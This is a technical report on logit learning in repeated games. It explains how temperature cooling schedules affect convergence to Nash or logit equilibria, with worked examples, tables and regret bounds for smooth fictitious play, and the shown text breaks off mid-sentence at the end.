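# Lowering the temperature in logit learning: cooling schedules, the equilibria they reach and the speed of convergence

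## Logit choice, temperature and the games used as examples

Logit learning is a family of rules for playing the same game repeatedly. Each time a player chooses, she compares the payoffs of her actions and picks one at random, with odds that favour actions with higher payoffs. The temperature τ, a positive number, sets how strongly the odds favour them. At a very high temperature she chooses almost uniformly, and near zero she almost always takes an action with the highest payoff. If play settles while τ is fixed, it settles near a smoothed version of an equilibrium. Lowering τ over the rounds can bring play to an equilibrium of the game itself, and the rule for lowering it is called a cooling schedule.

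In 1951 George Brown introduced fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the average of the opponents' past play, as a way of computing equilibria. In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick and colleagues brought slow cooling from physics into optimisation as simulated annealing. Log-linear learning goes back to the economist Lawrence Blume's 1993 work on random strategy revision, including *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*. *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1995) replaced the exact best response of fictitious play with an exponential choice rule, a method now called smooth fictitious play.

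### Games and equilibria

A finite game has players $1,\dots,N$, a finite action set $A_i$ for each player, and a payoff $u_i(a)$ to each player for every action profile $a=(a_1,\dots,a_N)$. Writing $a=(a_i,a_{-i})$ separates player $i$'s action from everyone else's. A strategy $\pi_i$ is a probability distribution over $A_i$, and $u_i(\pi)$ is the expected payoff when all players draw their actions independently. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against the others:

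$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i})=\arg\max_{\pi_i}\,u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

Expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities, so at least one single action is always a best response. A profile $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium when every $\pi_i$ is a best response to $\pi_{-i}$. For other profiles, the Nash gap is the most that any player could gain by deviating alone:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi)=\max_i\,\max_{a_i\in A_i}\,\bigl[u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\bigr].$$

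The largest gain any player can get by changing strategy alone is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Some authors add up the players' gains instead, so comparing published figures requires checking which measure each one uses.

This report uses two small games as examples throughout. Game P comes from *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024). Each cell lists the row player's payoff first, and the potential follows in brackets.

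| Game P | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 5, 2 (4) | −1, −2 (0) |
| Row plays B | −5, −4 (−6) | 1, 4 (2) |

The bracketed numbers make this a potential game: a single function $\Phi$ tracks every player's incentives, in the sense that

$$u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(a)=\Phi(b,a_{-i})-\Phi(a)$$

for every profile $a$, every player $i$ and every action $b$ to which she could switch. If the column player stays at A and the row player moves from B to A, for instance, the row player gains 10 and the potential rises from −6 to 4. The pure equilibria are (A,A) and (B,B). There is also a mixed one, in which the row player chooses A with probability 2/3 and the column player with probability 1/6. At (A,B) the row player could gain 2 by moving and the column player 4, so the Nash gap there is 4.

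(A,A) is the potential maximiser, but the column player prefers (B,B), where she earns 4 instead of 2. A learning rule that finds the highest potential therefore does not necessarily reach every player's preferred outcome.

Game Z is zero-sum, and the table shows only what the row player receives. The column player pays it.

| Game Z | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 2 | −1 |
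| Row plays 2 | −1 | 1 |

No cell is stable. From (1,1), the column player moves to 2, then the row player moves to 2, then the column player returns to 1, and then the row player does too. If the column player chooses action 1 with probability $q$, the row player's two actions have expected payoffs $3q-1$ and $1-2q$, which are equal at $q=0.4$. The same calculation for the column player also gives 0.4. In the only equilibrium, both players choose their first action with probability 0.4, and the value of the game (the row player's average payoff) is 0.2.

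### Logit choice and entropy

Suppose a player's actions would pay $u(a)$. Logit choice at temperature τ gives each action the probability

$$p(a)=\frac{\exp(u(a)/\tau)}{\sum_{b}\exp(u(b)/\tau)}.$$

Many papers use the inverse temperature $\beta=1/\tau$, so a large β means a low temperature. The odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ are $\exp\bigl((u(a)-u(b))/\tau\bigr)$. Adding a constant to every payoff therefore changes nothing, while doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving τ. Temperature is measured in units of payoff, so a value of τ means little unless the reader knows how far apart the payoffs are. Payoff scales can differ between theorems. Maddux and colleagues, for example, scale payoffs and potential to lie between 0 and 1. The potential of Game P spans 10 units, so a temperature of 0.1 on their scale corresponds to τ = 1 in the table above.

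The formula may look arbitrary, but it solves a simple optimisation problem. Among all probability distributions, logit choice is the one that maximises

$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a)+\tau H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is zero when one action is chosen with certainty and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when the choice is uniform among $n$ actions. Differentiating the objective with respect to $p(a)$, with a multiplier $\mu$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, gives $u(a)-\tau(\ln p(a)+1)-\mu=0$, so $p(a)$ must be proportional to $\exp(u(a)/\tau)$. The objective is strictly concave, so this distribution is the unique maximizer. It follows, as *DICE* (2026) shows, that the expected payoff of a logit choice is at most $\tau\ln n$ below that of the best action.

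The logit formula can also be derived from random payoff shocks. In *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2001) consider a player who chooses the action with the highest payoff after an independent random shock is added to each payoff. If the shocks follow an extreme value distribution with scale τ, her choice probabilities are the logit ones. Hofbauer and Sandholm also show that any well-behaved random shocks can be described equivalently as a penalty on the player's mixed strategy, with no randomness in the payoffs. The converse is false, because with four or more actions no random shocks reproduce the choices that come from the penalty $-\sum_a\ln p(a)$. The penalty description is therefore more general. *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013) interprets the penalty as a control cost that discourages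 pure strategies.

If three actions have payoffs 1, 0.5 and 0, their weights at τ = 0.3 are $e^{3.33}\approx 28.0$, $e^{1.67}\approx 5.3$ and 1. These add up to 34.3, so the best action has probability 28.0/34.3, or about 0.817.

| τ | Probabilities of the three actions | Expected payoff | Entropy | Payoff + τ × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.660 | 1.020 | 1.680 |
| 0.3 | 0.817, 0.154, 0.029 | 0.894 | 0.557 | 1.061 |
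| 0.05 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.99998 | 0.0005 | 1.000002 |

The last column falls as the choice gets better. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses the same three payoffs to warn that anyone who monitors the entropy-weighted objective during cooling will see it drop, even though only the entropy bonus has been lost. Payoffs and Nash gaps should be calculated from the original game.

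### Logit equilibrium

When every player makes a logit choice, each player's payoffs depend on the others' probabilities, which depend on hers in turn. A logit equilibrium is a profile where all of this is consistent:

$$\pi_i(a_i)=\frac{\exp\bigl(u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i})/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{b\in A_i}\exp\bigl(u_i(b,\pi_{-i})/\tau\bigr)}\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a_i.$$

The logit equilibrium is the best-known case of a quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) named these equilibria in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proved that they exist and fitted them to experimental data on how people play.

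For Game Z, Garrido-Merchán computes logit equilibria in which the row and column players choose their first actions with probabilities 0.489 and 0.391 at τ = 1, 0.418 and 0.387 at τ = 0.2, and 0.404 and 0.396 at τ = 0.05. Both probabilities approach 0.4, their value at the mixed Nash equilibrium, but don't reach it. *Game-theoretical control with continuous action sets* (2014) explains why. At a mixed Nash equilibrium, all the actions a player uses earn the same payoff. In Game Z, both of the row player's actions pay 0.2 at that point, so logit choice would give each a probability of 0.5 at any temperature. She chooses her first action with probability 0.4 only if the column player's probabilities differ slightly from their Nash equilibrium values.

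In Game P, the number of logit equilibria depends on the temperature. At τ = 10 there is only one, in which the row player chooses A with probability 0.59 and the column player chooses A with probability 0.48. At τ = 1 there are three, one near each of the Nash equilibria. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (2026) studies how high the temperature must be to guarantee a single logit equilibrium. In a standard two-action example, its bound coincides with the temperature at which one equilibrium splits into several.

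### What the players respond to

Learning rules that share the logit formula can still behave quite differently, because they feed different payoffs into it.

In smooth fictitious play, each player uses the frequencies of her opponents' actions over the past $n$ rounds to work out what each of her own actions would earn, then makes a logit choice based on those payoffs. In *Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play*, Faure and Benaïm (2011) study the version in which the temperature falls towards zero as $n$ grows.

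In each round of log-linear learning, one randomly chosen player makes a logit choice against the others' current actions, while the rest repeat their last action. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012) call the same process logit dynamics in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*. The chosen player needs to remember only the last round, but she must know the payoff each of her actions would give against the current profile.

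Payoff-based learning requires much less information, because the player need not see her opponents or know her payoff table. She keeps an estimate for each of her own actions, updates it from the payoffs she receives, and makes a logit choice among the estimates. For one rule of this kind, *An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games* (2011) shows that the rest points are Nash equilibria of a modified game, in which each player's payoff includes an entropy bonus with weight 1/β. These equilibria are the logit equilibria of the original game.

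The three rules can respond differently to the same history. Suppose that in ten rounds of Game P the column player has chosen A three times and B seven times, most recently B. The row player has chosen A twice, both times against B, and B in the other eight rounds. Let τ = 1.

- Against the average of past play, A would earn 0.8 and B −0.8, so smooth fictitious play chooses A with probability 0.83.
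- Against the current action, A would earn −1 and B 1. Log-linear learning chooses A with probability 0.12, if it is the row player's turn.
- Her own trials gave an average of −1 from A and −1.25 from B. A payoff-based learner who uses these averages chooses A with probability 0.56, mostly because she happened to try A at bad moments and B at worse ones.

### Why cool, and along which schedule

Chance moves keep a player trying actions whose payoffs she would otherwise misjudge. They also stop an opponent from predicting her, which matters because, as *Conditional Universal Consistency* points out, an opponent who can foresee a player's next action can defeat any deterministic rule. Finally, they let play leave a poor equilibrium. In Game P, the easier path from (B,B) to (A,A) under log-linear learning starts with the row player giving up 2 units of payoff. On her turn she does so with probability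 $1/(1+e^{2/\tau})$, which is 0.12 at τ = 1, 0.0013 at τ = 0.3 and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at τ = 0.05. But chance moves also disrupt the good equilibrium once play has reached it. At τ = 1 the column player abandons (A,A) on about one turn in 56. A cooling schedule therefore has to keep the temperature high long enough for players to explore and leave poor equilibria, but lower it while enough rounds remain to benefit from the better one. Play can also be unstable at low temperatures. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026) finds that lowering τ brings the logit equilibrium closer to Nash, but its guarantee that play stays near that equilibrium holds only above a certain temperature.

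The common schedules are these, with $t$ counting rounds from zero. The three right-hand columns give the temperature for the example parameters.

| Schedule | Formula | Example | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $\tau_t=\tau_0$ | $\tau_0=0.3$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Stepwise | $\tau_t=\theta_{\lfloor t/L\rfloor}$, with $\theta_0>\theta_1>\dots$ | $L=1000$, $\theta_k=1/(k+1)$ | 1 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
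| Logarithmic | $\tau_t=c/\ln(t+2)$ | $c=1$ | 0.216 | 0.109 | 0.072 |
| Power-law | $\tau_t=\tau_0(t+1)^{-\alpha}$ | $\tau_0=1$, $\alpha=1/2$ | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Geometric | $\tau_t=\tau_0r^t$, with $0<r<1$ | $\tau_0=1$, $r=0.999$ | 0.905 | 0.00005 | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ |

A fixed temperature still has to be chosen well, and *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication* (2026) treats the choice as a design problem, with a temperature for each game. The falling schedules differ most in how many rounds they need to halve the temperature again. On the logarithmic schedule, each halving roughly squares the total number of rounds. With $c=1$, τ reaches 0.1 after about 22,000 rounds and 0.05 after about 485 million. On the power law schedule with exponent 1/2, each halving multiplies the total number of rounds by four. The geometric schedule in the table needs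 another 693 rounds for each halving, whatever the current temperature.

In practice, simulated annealing tends to use geometric cooling. *A Time-Dependent TSP Formulation for the Design of an Active Debris Removal* (2019), which plans routes for a spacecraft that clears orbital debris, calls it the most common choice because the logarithmic schedule, though supported by proofs, cools too slowly. Its own schedule is both geometric and stepwise, since it holds the temperature for $L$ steps before each cut. It reports that cooling factors are typically between 0.7 and 0.999 and are chosen by trial and error. *An improved variant of simulated annealing that converges under fast cooling* (2019) also works with power-law and exponential cooling, but for a modified algorithm. In smooth fictitious play, cooling usually follows a power law, which authors tend to state in terms of β. The lecture notes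 *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) say that letting β grow like $\sqrt t$, so that τ falls like $1/\sqrt t$, is often the best choice for proving convergence.

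## How cold play must become to approximate an equilibrium

The right final temperature for a cooling schedule depends on what the run should achieve. Someone who will accept any Nash equilibrium can judge play by its Nash gap. In a potential game, the goal may be to reach the potential maximiser specifically. A player who knows nothing about her opponents may want only her regret to vanish, which concerns her average payoff and does not require anyone's play to settle. Someone who will use the strategies from the final round needs the last iterate to be close to an equilibrium.

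Play can meet one of the last two targets and miss the other. Garrido-Merchán runs fictitious play on matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. After 20,000 rounds each player's overall frequency of heads is 0.5025, close to the equilibrium value of 1/2. But in any single round each player chooses one side with certainty, and an opponent who knew which would always win. A second run, on rock-paper-scissors, uses multiplicative weights, in which each player makes a logit choice based on the total payoff each action would have earned so far. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the starting weights, this is logit choice against average payoffs at τ = 10/t, so by round 2,000 the temperature is 0.005. By then the first player's probability of rock has drifted from 0.4 to 0.138, further from the equilibrium value of 1/3, although the average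 over all rounds still converges.

In a two-player zero-sum game those averages may be enough, because their Nash gap is at most the sum of the two players' regrets. In other games, vanishing regret guarantees only convergence to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are distributions over joint profiles from which no player would gain by committing to one action beforehand.

A low final temperature is not enough to guarantee that play approximates an equilibrium. Play must also come close to the logit equilibrium or long-run distribution for that temperature, which usually takes more rounds at lower temperatures.

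### The Nash gap at a given temperature

At a logit equilibrium, each player's strategy maximises her expected payoff plus τ times her entropy, given what the others do. One alternative is to play a single action $a$ with certainty, which has zero entropy. Since this cannot be an improvement,

$$u_i(a,\pi_{-i})\le u_i(\pi)+\tau H(\pi_i)\le u_i(\pi)+\tau\ln n_i,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of actions she has. Subtracting $u_i(\pi)$ and taking the largest value over actions and players gives

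$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi)\le\tau\ln n,$$

with $n$ the largest number of actions any player has. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* uses the same argument for a large population of players. For a player who only wants small regret, $\tau\ln n$ is likewise the most that randomness alone can cost her against the average of past play.

| Number of actions | τ at which τ ln n = 0.01 | Highest τ that always keeps the gap within 0.01 |
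|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0144 | 0.0359 |
| 10 | 0.0043 | 0.0091 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0023 |

Under the usual bound, going from two actions to 1,000 requires a temperature only ten times lower. The last column uses the exact maximum loss, which for a logit chooser with $n$ actions is $w\tau$, where $w$ solves $we^w=(n-1)/e$. This loss occurs when all her inferior actions fall short of the best one by the same, worst-case amount. The usual bound overstates it by a factor of about 2.5 with two actions and 1.6 with 1,000.

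Play is rarely exactly at a logit equilibrium. If no player can raise her entropy-weighted payoff by more than δ, the same steps give a Nash gap of at most $\tau\ln n+\delta$. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (Gemp, Marris and Piliouras, 2023) proves a bound of this kind and uses it to compute equilibria. The method looks for a profile at which each player's actions are all almost equally good once the entropy term is included. That term keeps every probability positive, so the method can also approximate equilibria in which players leave some actions unused.

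*Stabilization Limits* guarantees stability only above a certain temperature, which limits how small the first part of this error can be. The threshold is a constant $L$ that measures how strongly payoffs respond to changes in play, so within the guarantee the bound on the gap is at least $L\ln n$, whatever the rule's other settings. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so colder play may also be stable.

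Temperature is measured in units of payoff, so these figures need rescaling for each game. Gemp and colleagues put payoffs between 0 and 1, so a gap of 0.01 is one percent of the range. The row player's payoffs in Game P run from −5 to 5, so one percent of her range is 0.1, and τ = 0.144 gives the same guarantee as τ = 0.0144 on the unit scale. In a potential game, all players' payoffs should be divided by the same number. The column player's range in Game P is 8, so dividing each player's payoffs by her own range would in effect run the two players at different temperatures, and their payoff changes would no longer match a single potential.

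A small Nash gap also does not mean that the strategies are close to an equilibrium, as Garrido-Merchán warns. Suppose a player has two actions with payoffs of 1 and 0.99, whatever the others do. At τ = 0.0144 she chooses the worse action a third of the time. Her gap is only 0.0033, yet in the Nash equilibrium she never uses that action. Reducing its probability to one percent requires τ = 0.0022. For the last iterate to be close to a pure equilibrium, the temperature must be well below the payoff differences between the right action and the wrong ones, and these differences may be much smaller than the acceptable gap.

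McKelvey and Palfrey proved that any limit of logit equilibria as τ falls to zero is a Nash equilibrium. *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium* (2019) adds a uniform version: at a low enough temperature, every logit equilibrium of every game of a given size lies close to a Nash equilibrium of the same game or one with almost the same payoffs. In the example just given, a payoff change of 0.01 would make both actions equally good, so every mixture of them would be an equilibrium.

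If cooling stops at too high a temperature, learning can have rest points that correspond to no Nash equilibrium. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, find such additional rest points in games with a single Nash equilibrium. These points persist over a range of temperatures and disappear only as both players' temperatures approach zero.

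### Reaching the potential maximiser

At a fixed temperature log-linear learning keeps moving between profiles, but the share of rounds it spends at each one settles down. In a potential game this long-run distribution is

$$\mu(a)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\Phi(a))}{\sum_{b}\exp(\beta\,\Phi(b))}.$$

To see why, take two profiles $a$ and $b$ that differ only in player $i$'s action. Play moves from $a$ to $b$ when chance selects player $i$ and she picks her action in $b$. The logit formula has the same denominator for the move back, because the other players' actions are the same. Hence

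$$\frac{P(a\to b)}{P(b\to a)}=e^{\beta[u_i(b)-u_i(a)]}=e^{\beta[\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)]}=\frac{\mu(b)}{\mu(a)}.$$

If profiles occur with frequencies μ, moves from $a$ to $b$ are exactly as common as moves from $b$ to $a$, and the frequencies stay as they are. Play can get from any profile to any other, so only one distribution has this property. For Game P, whose potentials are 4, 2, 0 and −6, the formula gives these values:

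| β | τ | (A,A) | (B,B) | (A,B) | Average shortfall from the highest potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.000006 | 0.005 |

At β = 1, play is at one of the two pure Nash equilibria in 98.4% of rounds, so cooling can stop there if either equilibrium is acceptable. However, (B,B) is still played in more than a tenth of rounds, so singling out (A,A) requires a higher β. Each additional unit of β divides the odds of (B,B) against (A,A) by $e^2$, or about 7.4, because their potentials differ by 2.

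The same reasoning works for any potential game. Let Δ be the difference between the highest potential and the next highest, and suppose $M$ profiles maximise the potential and $K$ do not. The long-run probability of being at one of the $K$ others is at most $(K/M)e^{-\beta\Delta}$, so it is below δ once

$$\beta\ge\frac1\Delta\ln\frac{K}{M\delta}.$$

For a one percent chance in Game P this gives β = 2.85, although the exact figure is 2.30.

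When Δ is tiny, insisting on the exact maximiser is wasteful. Maddux and colleagues ask instead that the expected potential be within ε of its maximum, on their scale from 0 to 1. Writing $M_\varepsilon$ for the number of profiles within ε of the maximum and $K_\varepsilon$ for the number of others, they show that it is enough to have

$$\beta\ge\frac{1}{\max\{\varepsilon,\Delta\}}\ln\left[\frac{K_\varepsilon}{M_\varepsilon}\left(\frac1\varepsilon-1\right)\right].$$

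Ten players with four actions each have 1,048,576 profiles. If only one profile is within 0.01 of the maximum and the next best is just outside that range, the condition with ε = 0.01 gives β ≈ 1,850, or τ ≈ 0.00054. A Nash gap of 0.01 at a logit equilibrium with four actions per player requires only τ = 0.0072, which is 13 times as high. The difference grows with the number of players, because β grows with the logarithm of the number of profiles, which itself grows exponentially.

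The required $\beta$ need not grow with the number of players when they form large groups of interchangeable players. *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games* (2015) shows this for a modified form of log-linear learning. With $m$ groups, $s$ actions and a constant $\lambda$ that limits how steeply the potential varies, the expected potential is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its maximum if $\beta\ge\frac{4m(s-1)}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{8\lambda ms}{\varepsilon}$.

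Very cold play also requires players to observe their payoffs accurately. The guarantee of Maddux and colleagues allows bounded errors in these observations, but requires them to be no larger than τ/2. If two actions' payoffs have errors of that size in opposite directions, the odds between the actions change by a factor of $e$. In the ten-player example, the error limit is less than 0.0003 of the payoff range.

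Whether colder play benefits the players depends on their payoffs, not only on the potential. In Game P the potential maximiser, (A,A), also has the highest total payoff, 7 against 5 at (B,B). Adding 5 to the row player's payoff whenever the column player chooses B leaves the potential and the course of log-linear learning unchanged, because the row player's own choice does not affect this bonus. But (B,B) now gives the players 6 and 4, both more than the 5 and 2 they get at (A,A), and colder play makes them worse off. The average total payoff in the long run falls from 7.27 at β = 1 to 7.05 at β = 2 and 7.01 at β = 3.

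In *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010) propose judging logit play by this long-run average. They find that in a three-player congestion game, at every temperature, this average exceeds the total payoff of the worst Nash equilibrium.

*The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (Penna, 2015) compares the possible losses in a larger class of games, where each player places a job on one of $m$ identical machines and wants a lightly loaded one. The social cost is the heaviest load. According to earlier results that Penna cites, the social cost at the worst potential maximiser is between 19/18 and 3/2 times the optimum. At the worst pure equilibrium, it is almost twice the optimum when there are many machines, so aiming for the highest potential does help here.

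That advantage depends on players moving one at a time. Penna shows that if any group of players may revise at once, every state can keep positive long-run probability as the noise vanishes, including those with all jobs on one machine, where the cost approaches $m$ times the optimum. Suppose two of three equal jobs are on the first machine and one is on the second. Either player on the first machine would lose nothing by moving alone, but if both move together, all three jobs end up on the second.

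### Mixed equilibria

The actions used at a mixed equilibrium have equal expected payoffs, and logit choice gives such actions equal probabilities. It therefore cannot exactly reproduce a mixed equilibrium with unequal probabilities, as happened in Game Z. Leslie and Collins show in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* that the same limitation generally applies to players who choose by the estimated values of their actions, though they can reach a logit equilibrium with smoothed best responses. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is uniform, so temperature introduces no bias.

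For two actions $a$ and $b$, the logit formula rearranges to

$$u_i(a,\pi_{-i})-u_i(b,\pi_{-i})=\tau\ln\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\pi_i(b)}.$$

As play approaches a mixed equilibrium, the ratio on the right approaches its equilibrium value, so the payoff difference on the left must shrink in proportion to τ. If the difference shrank faster, the player's choice probabilities would move towards equality. If it shrank more slowly, she would end up almost always choosing one action.

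In Game Z, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose their first actions. The row player's first action pays $5q-2$ more than her second, and the column player's pays $2-5p$ more than hers. The two logit conditions become

$$q=0.4+\frac{\tau}{5}\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad p=0.4-\frac{\tau}{5}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Solving the equations numerically gives:

| τ | Row, $p$ | Column, $q$ | Column's payoff difference, $2-5p$ | Nash gap | τ ln 2 |
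|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | −0.443 | 0.173 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.4087 | 0.3926 | −0.0436 | 0.0171 | 0.0693 |
| 0.01 | 0.4008 | 0.3992 | −0.0041 | 0.0016 | 0.0069 |

At low temperatures, both probabilities differ from 0.4 by about 0.08τ, and the Nash gap is about 0.16τ. In this game, τ must therefore be about 0.06 for a gap of 0.01, which is much higher than the 0.0144 given by the general bound.

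Such small payoff differences make cold play very sensitive to small changes in the opponent's strategy. At τ = 0.01, a rise of 0.002 in the column player's probability, from 0.3992 to 0.4012, raises the row player's logit probability of choosing her first action from 0.40 to about 0.65. At τ = 1, the same rise changes it by less than 0.003. To keep the last iterate near a mixed equilibrium, players must therefore know the differences between their payoffs to well within τ.

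## Cooling when players respond to the average of past play

In smooth fictitious play with a falling temperature, a player with $d$ actions keeps one running average per action. Let $n$ be the number of rounds already played.

1. In the first round, choose uniformly at random.
2. After $n$ rounds, compute for each action $a$ the average payoff $\bar u_n(a)$ that it would have earned against the opponent's actions so far.
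3. Read $\tau_n=1/\beta_n$ from the cooling schedule and choose each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\bar u_n(a)/\tau_n)$.
4. Observe the opponent's new action $b$ and update every average:

$$\bar u_{n+1}(a)=\bar u_n(a)+\frac{u(a,b)-\bar u_n(a)}{n+1}.$$

The player needs to observe the opponent's actions and know her own payoffs, but she doesn't need to know the opponent's payoffs or method. Step 4 divides each new observation by $n+1$, while step 3 multiplies the averages by a growing β. Whether a schedule works depends largely on which of these two effects is stronger.

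### How fast the temperature may fall

Fudenberg and Levine showed that a low enough fixed temperature keeps long-run regret below any chosen positive level. Drew Fudenberg and Satoru Takahashi later asked whether regret disappears if the temperature goes to zero. Faure and Benaïm proved that it does, with probability one, if β tends to infinity and $\beta_n\le n^\nu$ for some ν below 1. This holds for any strategy the opponent uses, including one that depends on all past play, as long as the two players randomise independently within each round.

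Their proof follows a quantity slightly larger than the regret. Let $\bar y$ be the opponent's average play, $\bar\pi$ the player's average payoff, and

$$V=\max_x\bigl[u(x,\bar y)+\tau H(x)\bigr]-\bar\pi .$$

Since entropy is at most $\ln d$, $V$ exceeds the regret by no more than $\tau\ln d$. Now measure time by $s=\ln n$ and ignore chance for the moment. If the opponent currently plays $z$ and the player's logit choice is $x$, the averages move according to

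$$\frac{d\bar y}{ds}=z-\bar y,\qquad \frac{d\bar\pi}{ds}=u(x,z)-\bar\pi .$$

Because $x$ already maximises the bracket in $V$, small changes in $x$ have no first-order effect on it. At a fixed τ the maximum therefore changes at the rate $u(x,z)-u(x,\bar y)$. Subtracting the change in $\bar\pi$ removes $u(x,z)$, and with it everything the opponent is doing now:

$$\frac{dV}{ds}=\bar\pi-u(x,\bar y)=-V+\tau H(x)\le -V+\tau\ln d .$$

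A fall in τ can only lower $V$ further. So $V$ shrinks until it is of the order of the current temperature, then falls with it. This makes $V$ a Lyapunov function, a quantity whose decrease forces a system towards a target. Unusually, the function itself changes with time, through τ, so Faure and Benaïm had to extend the standard convergence theorem.

Faure and Benaïm need the power ν to be below 1 once they restore randomness and discrete rounds to the model. At lower temperatures, a small error in the averages changes the logit choice more, so errors can grow. To bound this growth, they divide the run into windows that get shorter on the logarithmic clock as β grows. They then need the error in window $k$ to be at most $k^{-r}$ for some $r$ strictly between 1 and $(1+\nu)/(2\nu)$, and no such $r$ exists at ν = 1.

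### A schedule that is too fast

Their counterexample shows that this is more than a weakness of the proof. It uses matching pennies, with a payoff of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The opponent plays heads in odd rounds and tails in even ones. The player's prior belief counts as one extra round, one third heads and two thirds tails.

After an even number $n$ of rounds, the share of heads in her record is $\frac12-\frac{1}{6(n+1)}$, so tails looks better by $\frac{1}{3(n+1)}$. After an odd number, the share is $\frac12+\frac{1}{3(n+1)}$, so heads looks better by $\frac{2}{3(n+1)}$. In both cases the opponent next plays the side that looks worse, so a player without smoothing loses every round and earns 0. Always playing heads would have earned 1/2, so her regret is 1/2.

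With β = n, the logit rule multiplies these shrinking leads by $n$. The log-odds of the wrong side tend to 1/3 in odd rounds and 2/3 in even ones, so her chances of a match tend to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1/3}}\approx0.417\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+e^{2/3}}\approx0.339 .$$

Her average payoff tends to 0.378 and her regret to 0.122. More rounds do not help, because the temperature falls exactly as fast as the leads do. The same calculation for other schedules gives:

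| β after n rounds | Long-run regret against the alternating opponent |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt n$ | 0 |
| $n/10$ | 0.0125 |
| $n$ | 0.122 |
| $10n$ | 0.482 |
| No smoothing | 0.5 |

### The link with exponential weights

Multiplicative weights, the rule behind the earlier rock-paper-scissors run, is also called exponential weights. It gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(\eta_nU_n(a))$, where $U_n(a)$ is the total payoff the action would have earned and $\eta_n$ is the learning rate. The total is $n$ times the average, so the rule coincides with smooth fictitious play when

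$$\beta_n=n\,\eta_n,\qquad \tau_n=\frac{1}{n\,\eta_n}.$$

A fixed temperature is thus a learning rate proportional to $1/n$, and β = n is a constant learning rate of 1. At a constant rate, the latest round always shifts the log-odds by as much as the first did, which is why the alternating opponent's influence never fades. The conversion is easy to get wrong. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives √t as the usual parameter for both rules, but for exponential weights it should be 1/√t.

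Kwon and Mertikopoulos (2014), in *A continuous-time approach to online optimization*, use this link to put numbers on Faure and Benaïm's theorem. If the player's payoffs span a range $R$ and the learning rate never rises, their bound for logit choice is

$$\text{regret after } n \text{ rounds}\;\le\;\tau_n\ln d+\frac{R^2}{8n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\eta_{k-1},\qquad \eta_0=\eta_1 .$$

The first term is the loss from randomness at the current temperature, and the second is the loss from reacting only once per round, after the opponent has moved. Lowering the temperature reduces the first term and raises the second. For a constant learning rate $c$ and payoffs between 0 and 1, the second term is $c/8$. With β = n it equals 0.125, and the alternating opponent causes a loss of 0.122, so the bound is nearly tight in that case.

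For two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and $\beta_n=n^\nu$, the bound works out as follows.

| ν | τ at n = 10,000 | Cost of randomness | Cost of whole rounds | Bound at n = 10,000 | Bound at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.0693 | 0.0005 | 0.070 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0069 | 0.0025 | 0.0094 | 0.0009 |
| 0.75 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.0167 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

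The two terms in the regret bound shrink like $n^{-\nu}$ and $n^{-(1-\nu)}$, so the bound falls fastest when $\nu=1/2$. The bound also covers schedules just outside Faure and Benaïm's theorem, such as $\beta_n=n/\ln n$, although regret then falls extremely slowly. Regret vanishes as long as $\beta_n$ tends to infinity and $\beta_n/n$ tends to zero.

Choosing the constant as well as the power gives

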